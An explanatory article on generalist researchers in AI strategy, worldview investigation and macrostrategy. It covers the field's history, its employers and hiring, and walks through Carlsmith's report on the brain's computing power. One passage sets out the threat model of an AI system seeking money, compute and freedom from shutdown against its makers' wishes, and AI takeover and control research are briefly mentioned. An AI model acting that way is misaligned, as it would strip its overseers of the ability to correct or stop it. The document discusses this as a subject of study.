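# Generalist researchers in AI strategy, worldview investigation and macrostrategy

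## What do macrostrategy and worldview researchers do?

Some philanthropic foundations and research organisations employ people to answer very large questions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as when it will arrive, how fast it will change the economy and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. These questions involve machine learning, economics, philosophy and forecasting. Generalist researchers work on them professionally without being recognised specialists in most of those fields. They usually produce a long report or a memo to a funder, often with probabilities for the main claims. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from a careers-advice charity, estimates that "probably only dozens" of people are dedicated to the AI-related part of this work.

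### Three names for overlapping work

Macrostrategy is research on which large developments matter most for humanity's long-run future and what people should do about them. The word comes from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a multidisciplinary group at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes much of the institute's macrostrategy as a search for "crucial considerations", which radically change the expected value of the available options. He compares finding one to discovering that one has been holding the map upside down.

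A 2003 paper by Bostrom shows this pattern. He argues that if what matters is the total amount of value in the universe, avoiding extinction is more important than spreading across space quickly. The premise seems to give humanity a strong reason to hurry, since resources go to waste every moment it waits. But a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible value, while extinction before the expansion begins would lose all of it.

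Macrostrategy is a broad subject. The page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* lists superintelligent AI, population ethics, game theory and why no one has detected alien civilisations. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Macrostrategy* describes the work as more abstract than research that ranks causes.

AI strategy is a narrower field that studies how the arrival of advanced AI may unfold and which actions would improve the outcome. It is hard to separate from macrostrategy. MATS's *Forethought*, a notice from a research-training programme, describes "AI macrostrategy" as strategic questions about how the transition to advanced AI will happen and how to prepare for it now, which is the same thing as AI strategy. The notice's topics include the speed of the transition, the concentration of power and the governance of space.

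Worldview investigation developed within effective altruism, which Sandberg describes as a research field and a practical community that looks for the best ways of doing good and puts them into practice. The philosopher Toby Ord made one of the movement's founding observations when he showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who fails to prioritise could easily lose 99 per cent of the good the money might have done. doc.surf's *Effective altruism*, a general reference article, traces the movement to several communities that began to converge in the late 2000s, including evidence-minded charity evaluators and people worried about superintelligent machines. The movement later drew heavy criticism when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruism, went bankrupt.

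A donor can use trial data to compare two malaria programmes, but comparing malaria with AI risk depends on broad beliefs about ethics and the future. Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker that commissioned many of the best-known reports in this field and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, called such a set of beliefs a worldview. It explained that acting only on its best guess would mean giving everything to one area, whether animal welfare, global catastrophic risks or global health. It chose instead to put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

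Worldview investigation is research meant to settle how plausible each worldview is, and its questions can be far removed from ordinary charity. 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview with an Open Philanthropy researcher, covers when advanced AI might arrive, how hard it would be to reach other solar systems, and whether we live in a simulation, among other subjects. The think tank Rethink Priorities has a Worldview Investigations team. Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations* lists moral uncertainty and trade-offs between humans and animals among the team's subjects, and 80,000 Hours notes that the team's work is not primarily about AI.

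A report on when advanced AI will arrive could count as worldview investigation if a funder commissions it, as AI strategy because of its subject, and as macrostrategy because of the time span it covers. 80,000 Hours says that the field has "no single agreed term" and that many employers who do macrostrategy never use the word.

### Should a funder spend more on AI risk now?

A 2026 job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, contains a version of this question. The organisation's global catastrophic risks division was on track to spend well over $1 billion that year and wanted a researcher to help decide where to set the funding bar (the minimum expected good per dollar required of a grant) and how to revise its views on the arrival of AI. An answer needs at least four things.

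One question these researchers study is when AI will reach a given level. Their estimates are called AI timelines, and they usually concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. A timeline is normally a probability distribution over years. For example, someone might give transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2045.

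Many such estimates start from training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The forecaster guesses how much compute a sufficiently capable system would need, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the year when the second figure reaches the first. In 1997, Bostrom used a simple version of this method to estimate that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg counts it as a strength that the method rests on a fairly predictable trend in hardware, but notes that it is sensitive to assumptions about the brain's computing power and that large improvements in algorithms could upset it. For example, if affordable compute doubles every year, a guess about the requirement that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about ten years.

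Forecasters can also survey experts, or extend a trend in what models can do. Coefficient Giving's advertisement cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview completed half of the tasks that take a skilled human about 16 hours, or possibly longer. To turn that into a date for transformative AI, forecasters must also judge how well the test tasks represent the rest of the economy.

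The probabilities in these forecasts are degrees of belief. If someone makes hundreds of forecasts, others can check whether about a fifth of the events she gave a 20 per cent chance actually happened. This check doesn't work for a single unprecedented event, and it can't be applied to forecasts for 2045 for a long time.

The pace of change after that date is a separate question, and one for economics. World output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Some generalist researchers have asked whether AI could bring explosive growth, of about 30 per cent a year or more, which would double output in under three years. The pace matters to funders because it determines how much time governments and companies have to notice and correct problems. It also affects whether a funder should spend now or invest the money and spend later.

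The danger is that an AI system pursuing a goal over a long period might seek money, computing power and freedom from shutdown against its makers' wishes, because these might be useful for almost any goal. Philosophers can examine whether this follows from what it is to have a goal, but machine learning research is needed to test whether current training methods produce systems with goals of that kind.

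Finally, these researchers work on ethics. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a philosophy working paper, defends the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most. It discusses the worries that we have no idea what those effects will be and that the argument depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Both worries bear directly on AI spending.

A deliberately crude formula shows how the ingredients combine:

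expected lives saved = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival) × share of the risk that the money removes × lives at stake

In an invented example, a funder is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on reducing AI risk. It puts the chance of transformative AI within the relevant period at 50 per cent, the chance that this kills everyone at 10 per cent, and the share of the risk that its money would remove at 1 per cent. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the grant would save 4 million lives in expectation, at $250 each. A more sceptical colleague puts the first two probabilities at 5 per cent and 1 per cent, which reduces the result to 40,000 lives, at $25,000 each. If the funder can save a life for $5,000 elsewhere, the AI grant is better only on the first set of estimates. But if the sceptic also counts a trillion future people, the cost falls to about $200 per life, and she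 would recommend the grant without changing her probabilities.

Either the ethics or the forecast alone can therefore reverse the answer. The factors also depend on one another. Growth is not in the formula, but it affects the share of risk that money can remove, because a fast transition leaves less time for any project to work. An early arrival date also makes slow projects less effective. A grant for doctoral training, for example, is of little use if the students graduate too late. The definitions have to match too. If the forecaster means a system that can do most jobs and the growth economist means one that can do all of them, multiplying their results gives a meaningless number.

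*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay on the field, distinguishes forecasting key variables, such as timelines and the difficulty of aligning AI with human intentions, from trying to combine them into a model that can guide action. Specialists can, at least in principle, make the forecasts, but no university department is devoted to combining them. Sandberg recalls that academic funders prefer research with a known track record and "a clear disciplinary home".

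Giving the whole question to one person has practical advantages. If a foundation instead commissioned four papers from four specialists, someone on its staff would still have to reconcile the definitions and multiply the estimates, and the foundation may well have to decide this year's budget before the papers are finished. Coefficient Giving has advertised for people who will talk to experts in each field, reach an overall view, "including in areas you know little about", and give tentative, imperfect answers quickly.

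### How the job differs from its neighbours

An academic specialist may work on any one of the ingredients, but answers to a different audience. Niel Bowerman, assistant director of FHI from 2015 to 2017, said in an interview for Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the currency of Oxford's philosophy faculty was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The specialist's work has the advantage that other people who know the literature have to accept it, a test that a generalist in a foundation may never face. Coefficient Giving warns applicants that they might be happier elsewhere if they want to spend a year on one question, or would rather publish than inform decision makers privately.

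Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems safer, often by running experiments on models, and they can see when an experiment fails. Macrostrategy researchers seldom get such direct feedback. 80,000 Hours warns that they often cannot check their conclusions against reality, partly because the systems they theorise about do not exist yet, and it suggests trying technical safety or AI governance first for the better feedback. It adds that a macrostrategy researcher has less influence over how the technology develops than a safety researcher inside a major AI company. Generalists may instead influence which problems other people work on.

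Grantmaking is the role closest to generalist research. When Open Philanthropy was hiring in late 2023 for its AI governance team, which aimed to give away more than $100 million a year, it described the work as finding promising grants, judging whether they were cost-effective, writing up the reasons and staying in touch with the recipients. The job also included checking the key claims behind the team's strategy, so the two roles overlap. But a grantmaker usually asks whether to give a particular organisation a particular sum, while a generalist researcher is more likely to ask whether the whole area should get twice as much money.

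### Breadth and error

People disagree about whether one person can do this well. A generalist may notice mistakes that fall between disciplines, where no specialist is looking, but may also miss mistakes that a specialist would catch quickly. If one term in the crude formula is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer will be too, however carefully the researcher has estimated the others.

Sandberg's history includes a case that favours breadth. Physicists had assessed whether particle accelerators might create something that could destroy the planet. Sandberg, Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out that when a calculation gives a minute probability of disaster, the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic can be far larger than that probability. According to Sandberg, this showed that the earlier analysis was somewhat flawed. He is describing his own paper, but the point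 is good, and it is more about reasoning under uncertainty than physics.

80,000 Hours gives an opposing example from before the field had a name. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* vividly described an imminent global famine. Governments acted on the fear of overpopulation. President Nixon signed a population commission into law, and many Indian states made water, ration cards and medical care conditional on sterilisation. The fears proved "wildly overblown", in 80,000 Hours' words. Ehrlich was a biologist, and his forecast depended heavily on future farm yields.

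## Who has employed these researchers, and whom do they hire?

Few organisations have paid people to do this work full time, and several of the best known have closed. Oxford University shut FHI, Bostrom's institute, in April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025, and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team wound down in the second half of that year. The remaining employers are mostly small non-profits, plus a few grantmakers whose staff do some research alongside their other work.

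### Two institutes at Oxford

FHI started in 2005 as a three-year project, funded by the donor James Martin through the Oxford research school named after him. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers apart from Bostrom. Sandberg, who worked there, says they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in funding. Their first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Academic expectations also constrained hiring, because faculty members from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels and had to understand a candidate's work.

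The institute took up AI gradually. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. According to Sandberg, the word "macrostrategy" emerged only in the institute's later years.

For about a decade FHI was short of money. Its main funders gave about £4 million in total up to 2016, according to Sandberg's figures. The Oxford Martin School gave 60 per cent of this, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors gave about 20 per cent each. Fundraising became much easier after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. But FHI never spent a large part of it, because the faculty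 had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped hiring altogether.

FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Many of them worked on biosecurity or AI governance, so fewer worked on macrostrategy. The institute had trouble finding generalists. Its jobs attracted a lot of interest, but Sandberg says candidates often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. In 2018 FHI therefore set up the Research Scholars Programme, which let promising young researchers spend two years there. It also funded doctoral students in subjects as far apart as law and zoology.

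The faculty froze fundraising and hiring in 2020. The AI governance group, by then the largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions, and many other researchers left in the following years. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg says it took reading and writing 308 emails, an amount of work one administrator jokingly named "the Oxford", to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

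A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the decision followed a regular review of how the university organises research, and praised the institute's contribution to the field. This doesn't explain what was wrong with the existing arrangement. Sandberg's report is more detailed, but he calls it neither unbiased nor complete.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018 and closed after seven years, was a more conventional academic body. It was set up to study unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and it drew on philosophy, economics and psychology. According to its *History of GPI*, it also wanted other academics to take up these questions, and its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals. Open Philanthropy helped fund GPI too, recommending two grants totalling about £2.4 million for operating costs, on top of its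 February 2023 support.

### Why did a grantmaker hire its own researchers?

Open Philanthropy funded both Oxford institutes and still employed its own researchers. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it reported that the couple had given over $4 billion through the organisation (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It could easily afford a few researchers, but it could also have left the research to the Oxford institutes.

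Ajeya Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 and wrote its best-known report on AI timelines, but she didn't lead on a grant until 2022. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she called her work "very strange" for a philanthropy, because she had spent those years writing long reports and posting them on the online forum LessWrong.

Cotra's explanation is mostly about Holden Karnofsky, who ran the AI team and was her manager. He badly wanted to know when advanced AI would arrive, how quickly it would then improve and how it might take over the world. Like Cotra, he valued having replies to the ten strongest counterarguments, and to the responses those replies would provoke. She thinks that under different leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid a group like FHI to do this research instead. Cotra shared Karnofsky's taste for deep research and valued working with him, so she may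 give him too much credit, but what happened after he left fits her account.

She also argues more generally that funders should do their own thinking, using technical safety research as her example. She says that between 2015 and 2022, Open Philanthropy based most of its grants in this area on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted the funder to understand which problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed and what success would mean.

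Cotra thinks that forming such views changes the details of what a funder supports, partly because a grantmaker who understands the problem can help researchers find a better version of their idea. She has sympathy for the objection that this takes a great deal of time, during which the funder gives out little money. On this argument, the funder will probably still be uncertain at the end and want to divide its money among several approaches, so it might as well rely on advisers from the start.

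She tested this approach in late 2023 and 2024 with a narrow call for proposals on testing AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. She is pretty happy with the result, although she concedes that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with far less effort. It is hard to tell who is right, because nobody knows which grants she would otherwise have made.

### How the in-house teams ended

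Karnofsky left in 2023. The remaining leaders were busier and knew less about AI, and Cotra says their demand for her kind of research "evaporated a little bit". She had written a big memo on how to make safety grants and wanted someone to argue with her about it, but they told her they were somewhat sceptical and she could try. She found the work lonely, and hiring people to help didn't solve the problem because she struggled to delegate and the plan was still vague.

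In September 2024 Cotra took four months off, then came back to advise Emily Oehlsen, the new head of the catastrophic risks division, on what the organisation had funded and what it believed about AI. Cotra says she preferred this arrangement. Karnofsky had been more like the head of an academic laboratory, interested in her results without fitting them into a larger project, whereas Oehlsen needed answers she would use. Cotra has since moved to METR.

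The other main authors left Open Philanthropy too. Tom Davidson, who wrote its best-known report on explosive growth, co-founded Forethought, a research group that started in 2024. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report on power-seeking AI, left for another job around the time the worldview investigations team ended.

By then Open Philanthropy had already closed a second research team. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy had advertised posts in a new cause prioritisation unit for global catastrophic risks. This was separate from the "long-running" worldview investigations unit, with which it occasionally worked. The worldview researchers took on speculative, high-level questions. The new team had work closer to the budget:

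- looking for new areas to fund
- evaluating past grants and comparing existing programmes
- answering research questions that grantmakers had no time for
- advising leaders on the funding bar and on how fast to spend the money

By mid-2025 this team no longer existed. Ozzie Gooen wrote on the EA Forum that he was a bit sad to learn this and didn't think anyone had announced it publicly. The team's leader in its last year replied that it had "never really achieved product-market fit", meaning it had not found a service its colleagues needed enough.

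The former head gave several reasons. The grantmaking teams already had wide remits, with more expertise and better contacts in their own areas than the central team had. In global health, a separate team could do more by studying new literatures and building quantitative models. On catastrophic risks, the team ended up supporting various other people's projects and trying to improve methods for evaluating grants. Leaders concluded that it wasn't on track to answer their most important questions and that its members would be more useful elsewhere.

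The worldview investigations team ended later in the year because its members left for other jobs, not because leadership decided to close it. The former head wrote that the catastrophic risks division then had little dedicated capacity for pure research, although grantmaking there overlaps a good deal with research.

This account is frank, and its author had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, so it is fairly good evidence that a central team of generalists can struggle to add much to the work of specialist grantmakers. It is weaker evidence about worldview research, because the leaders had not judged the worldview team a failure. They still let that team disappear, which is to be expected if Cotra is right that demand fell.

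Gooen thought the closure had probably limited ambitious work on comparing catastrophic risks. He said some of the large projects in this area would need a team, and he couldn't see who else would do them.

Coefficient Giving was soon looking for researchers again. In 2026 it advertised for someone to help set the funding bar, work that partly overlaps with that of the team it had closed. Its April listing, *Research Fellow and Strategy Fellow on the Cause Prioritization Team* (2026), also offered research posts, though possibly on the global health side. In another advertisement, it sought generalists mainly as grantmakers, whose research would help decide whether to fund something and how much to give.

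### The newer employers

The closest thing to a successor is Forethought, a non-profit that began in mid-2024. Its other co-founders are the philosopher Will MacAskill, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. In its launch announcement, Forethought named FHI and Open Philanthropy's worldview team as its inspirations and said it would concentrate on neglected problems other than aligning AI, such as how to govern an automated military and what rights to give digital beings. It also wanted to study what a really good future would look like, since most earlier work had been about avoiding catastrophe.

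Forethought planned to stay small. At launch, two wealthy donors had given it enough money to last until about March 2026, and it wanted another $1 million to $2 million to depend less on them and hire more people. It was still recruiting for an operations post in August 2026, so it has presumably found more money.

Rethink Priorities has kept its Worldview Investigations Team. It has advertised for a researcher to advise donors on questions raised by new money entering effective altruism, such as how a funder should behave when there are many large funders instead of a single dominant one, Coefficient Giving. Rethink Priorities has also started an AI strategy team, which had not published anything when 80,000 Hours wrote its guide to the field.

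The AI Futures Project has a narrower focus, trying to forecast how advanced AI will develop. It is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, and it updated the underlying model in December 2025. 80,000 Hours says it is also working on a positive vision of the future. Other possible employers do macrostrategy only as a sideline. Redwood Research, for example, mainly studies how to control and align AI systems, but its staff have also written about broader strategy.

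### What employers ask for

80,000 Hours says that organisations in this field often care more about an applicant's abilities than about formal qualifications. An academic post requires a PhD, but the other jobs have no essential prerequisites. Deep knowledge of a relevant subject such as economics, philosophy or AI can help, as can a record of good writing or time at a think tank.

For its 2023 cause prioritisation roles, Open Philanthropy wanted people who could make rough calculations from sparse data and build quantitative models that account for uncertainty. Candidates had to know at least one of its main catastrophic risk areas, write simply and quickly, and be able to interview academics and policymakers in many fields. It also expected them to comment thoughtfully on colleagues' work outside their own expertise.

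During the same hiring round, a team member told applicants that the role required no particular background knowledge. Most of the team had been working on global health less than a year earlier. Applicants who understood the field and had "at least superficial understanding" of the most advanced AI models would generally do better.

Those remarks fit poorly with the former head's later explanation that the grantmaking teams had more expertise. A critic could say that Open Philanthropy hired people who knew too little to be useful to specialists, but even a team of specialists might have known less about each area than the grantmakers did. The team had to compare AI with biosecurity and other risks, and hardly anyone is an expert in all of them.

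Forethought expects more research experience, at least for senior posts. Its 2025 advertisement *(Senior) Research Fellow* says that senior fellows should have a strong record of original research, "particularly in poorly understood, interdisciplinary domains". They also have to make progress with little guidance, because there may be no one who has thought more deeply about the question. Junior fellows need a record of becoming obsessed with a project, which need not have been research, and doing it well. They begin by working with senior colleagues and spend 20 to 50 per cent of their time exploring their own ideas.

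Applicants without a PhD still have to show they can do the work, usually to people already in the field. When Forethought launched, it said it aimed to hire from "the handful of people" with the best records on hard questions about AI's future. Hiring by track record avoids excluding talented people for lack of a degree. But a doctorate means that specialists in one subject have examined a long piece of the applicant's work, which a reputation among other generalists doesn't guarantee.

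Forethought's *Careers* page lists staff backgrounds in computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics. It also says the group would like to hire technical people who think about how future AI models might be built.

### Pay, selection and ways in

The jobs pay well compared with academic research. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered its cause prioritisation fellows about $143,700 a year, including a retirement contribution of about $18,700, and more to those living in San Francisco or Washington. In 2025 Forethought advertised £80,000 to £105,000 for research fellows in Britain and £130,000 to £150,000 for senior ones. It also offered visiting posts of three to twelve months, which would suit an academic on sabbatical.

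Open Philanthropy warned applicants that selection would probably take a lot of time, with several work tests and interviews, and it paid them for the time they spent on the tests. Such tests make sense for an employer that doesn't insist on degrees, since they show what someone can do with an unfamiliar question. But a short test can't show whether the applicant would notice a mistake that only a specialist would see, unless a specialist helps mark it.

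Newcomers can enter the field through MATS, where Forethought runs a stream on AI macrostrategy. 80,000 Hours also mentions fellowships at Constellation, the Future Impact Group and the Foresight Institute. It suggests people first spend 10 or 20 hours on a research question to see whether they like the work.

Some people who might be good at this work will choose something else. Cotra went straight from university to GiveWell, the charity evaluator, in 2016 because it seemed to go into the most intellectual depth about which charities were best. She says that if she had graduated in 2022, she would probably have done MATS and then tried to join an AI safety group.

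### How many people do this?

80,000 Hours' estimate of dozens of researchers is a guess, and it presumably leaves out most academics and grantmakers who spend only part of their time on AI macrostrategy. The figure is plausible, given that 80,000 Hours lists eleven organisations where someone might do this work and several of them mainly do something else. It names Forethought as the clearest example of an organisation that focuses on AI macrostrategy.

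Jobs are therefore scarce, and 80,000 Hours warns that employers are very selective. Employers also have trouble finding people. In 2025 Forethought offered £10,000 to anyone who recommended a successful candidate for senior fellow whom it would not otherwise have found.

The field is so small that the same names keep turning up. Forethought says the outside researchers it collaborates with include Toby Ord and Eric Drexler, who both worked at FHI, and Carlsmith, Davidson's former colleague at Open Philanthropy.

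## How does one person produce such a report?

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is a good one to follow from start to finish because he recorded so much about how he made it. He tried to work out how much computing power would be enough to do everything the brain can do. Carlsmith has an academic background in philosophy, but the question took him into neuroscience, computer science and physics, and he told readers that he was not an expert in any of them.

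He started with a question from his employer and built rough models of it. He read widely, interviewed specialists and showed drafts to anyone who might spot a mistake. Then he published a probability and a list of things he still didn't know.

### A question that grew

Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do what people can do. Earlier forecasters, notably Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had emphasised the date when available computers would be as powerful as the brain. Both men recognised the obvious objection that a powerful computer is no use without the right software, which might be very hard to create.

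Machine learning makes it possible to put a number on part of that difficulty. Developers train the software instead of writing it line by line, and training means running the system a great many times. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. So if you know roughly how much compute it takes to run a brain-like system, you can start to estimate how much it would take to train one. Ajeya Cotra drew on Carlsmith's analysis when estimating training compute for her timelines report.

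The project began with some arguments about the brain from Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Carlsmith says it eventually "broadened considerably". Cotra likewise told 80,000 Hours in January 2021 that she had expected to do a fairly simple evaluation of the advisers' arguments, but that complications turned it into a much longer project.

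The advisers' differing views complicated the work. In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) recalled her early impression that many of them accepted one fairly simple argument from the size of the brain to the cost of training a comparable AI system. When she began to examine it in mid-2019, she found that different advisers believed different versions, with different implications for the cost.

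Carlsmith had a similar surprise. People often talk about the brain's computing power as if it were a single number, and he assumed at first that they had an agreed meaning he hadn't come across. He came to think they probably didn't. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the same work, he compares the problem to building a bridge. Suppose the only bridge across a river is made of steel, and you want to build another out of bricks. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to makes little sense. You can ask how many bricks would be enough to do the same job, though a cleverer design might need far fewer.

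He therefore looked for an amount of computing power that would be enough, without trying to find the minimum. Philosophy had probably prepared him best for this part of the project. Anyone who mixed up the different meanings could have compared estimates of different things.

### Four methods of estimate

Carlsmith measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a computer performs each second. This leaves out memory and the speed at which a computer moves data, which he considered just as crucial. He chose FLOP/s mainly because Cotra's model needed it.

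He compared four methods, several of which gave more than one answer:

| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Retina, from Moravec's calculation | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Retina, from neural network models | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Visual cortex, from an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
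| Limit | The brain's energy supply | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with a graphics chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He put most weight on the mechanistic method. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumed that a neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives the number of spikes that reach synapses each second:

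low end: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10¹³

high end: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁵

A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to calculate the effect of each arriving spike. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷. He also checked whether this would be enough to calculate when each neuron fires. Divided among 10¹¹ neurons, the range gives each one between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s. He expected many computational neuroscientists to think the models at the top of that range are more detailed than necessary.

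Readers can easily follow the arithmetic and see where it could go wrong. Carlsmith used a lower firing rate than many earlier estimates did, and a rate ten times higher would mean ten times as many spikes. He was also unsure how much computation the brain needs for learning. One research group had needed a very large neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and scaling that up to the whole brain gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s, much higher than his estimate. Carlsmith gave this result little weight on its own, partly because a smaller network might be good enough.

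The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do to some extent. Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and motion, which he took to be the retina's function. But the retina does a lot more, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Estimates based on recent neural networks that predict the retina's output are at least 10,000 times higher. Both estimates then have to be scaled up to the whole brain, by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether one goes by weight, energy use, number of neurons or something else.

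Carlsmith compared the visual cortex with an image classifier that would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. In his middle estimate, he assumed that classifying images as well as a person does would take 100 times as much computation, and that people use 1 per cent of the visual cortex for it. That 1 per cent contains between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called the two assumptions "very made-up". Changing each by a factor of ten could change the answer by a factor of 100, and he took the result only as weak evidence that his main range wasn't much too low.

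The limit method looks more rigorous. In physics, Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, running on about 20 watts, can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary computer operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which would limit the brain to about 10²¹ such operations a second.

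But the brain may not work like an ordinary computer, and in theory a machine can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith was more impressed by a different argument from the experts, that the brain is warm, noisy and wasteful. A single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so the brain is unlikely to get more than one FLOP of useful work from that minimum amount of energy. He found this persuasive, but it is an argument about plausibility, and he admitted that the physical limit doesn't settle the matter by itself.

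The communication method had the least work behind it. Paul Christiano, another technical adviser, roughly estimated that the V100, a graphics chip of the time, moved information 10 to 300 times faster than the brain. This suggested that the chip might be at least as good as the brain at computation too, which would put the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith pointed out that comparing memory instead gives a higher estimate. On a simple count of synapses, it would take about 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips to match the brain's memory, and that many chips can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't checked the communication estimates and mentioned them mostly to encourage further work.

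### Talking to specialists

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 outside experts. He lists 25 under neuroscience (including Eve Marder, Konrad Kording and Anthony Zador) and eight under other fields. Some came from circles close to his own, including Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute.

Carlsmith published notes of many of these conversations, with the experts' approval, and cited them throughout. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* summarizes points Christiano made in conversation and in writing between autumn 2019 and spring 2020. Carlsmith gave weight to experts' intuitions and speculations, and repeated some factual claims he hadn't verified.

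Carlsmith didn't always defer to them. Zador told him that glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are not important to its computing, but Carlsmith thought there was fairly strong evidence that they play at least some part. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so even if a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including glia would probably less than double the total. That hardly matters in a range whose top is 10,000 times its bottom. A generalist can often work out whether a disagreement affects the answer without being able to say who is right.

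Electrical synapses, which are direct connections between cells, were harder to set aside. One expert suggested modelling them as if they sent a signal at every step of the simulation. With steps of a thousandth of a second, each would need about 1,000 updates a second, while an ordinary synapse might need only one. Electrical synapses would then have to be about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary ones to avoid dominating the calculation. Carlsmith's best guess was that they wouldn't add much, mainly because he had the sense that neuroscientists treat them as fairly minor. If neuroscientists had neglected them for some other reason, such as the difficulty of measuring them, he would have repeated their mistake.

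Carlsmith also didn't try to interview a representative sample, and he thought the people who agreed to talk to him, or whom other experts recommended, might well lean towards lower estimates. He often reports that various experts agreed with a claim, "though not all", so readers can't tell how neuroscientists in general would have divided. He suggested that future work gather more standardised and representative data on expert opinion.

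### From drafts to a probability

Seven people commented on early drafts or parts of them, and six more neuroscientists, whom Carlsmith doesn't name, read or commented on a later draft. Several colleagues at Open Philanthropy, including Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, also commented. This help was informal, and unlike a journal's referees, the outside readers had no say in whether the report came out.

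Comments can change a conclusion as well as correct mistakes. Several readers of an early draft of Cotra's timelines report thought she gave too little weight to the possibility that kinds of training that need less compute would be enough, and she increased that weight. Some of these readers expected AI to take a long time, so they weren't simply arguing for their own forecasts.

Cotra gives three reasons why two people might disagree about a forecast like hers. One may know more facts, for example about computer hardware, in which case the other will often accept the better figure. One may have modelled part of the problem in more detail, which can also be persuasive. Or they may have different intuitions about how much weight each consideration deserves. In her experience, most large and lasting disagreements about AI timelines are of this last kind, and making any progress on them can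 take a lot of time talking face to face. If she is right, comments on a draft will do more to improve the inputs than to get readers to agree on the answer.

Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. That figure is the middle of his main range, counting in powers of ten. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10 per cent. These probabilities come from what he calls his own "subjective synthesis" of the evidence, not from a formula.

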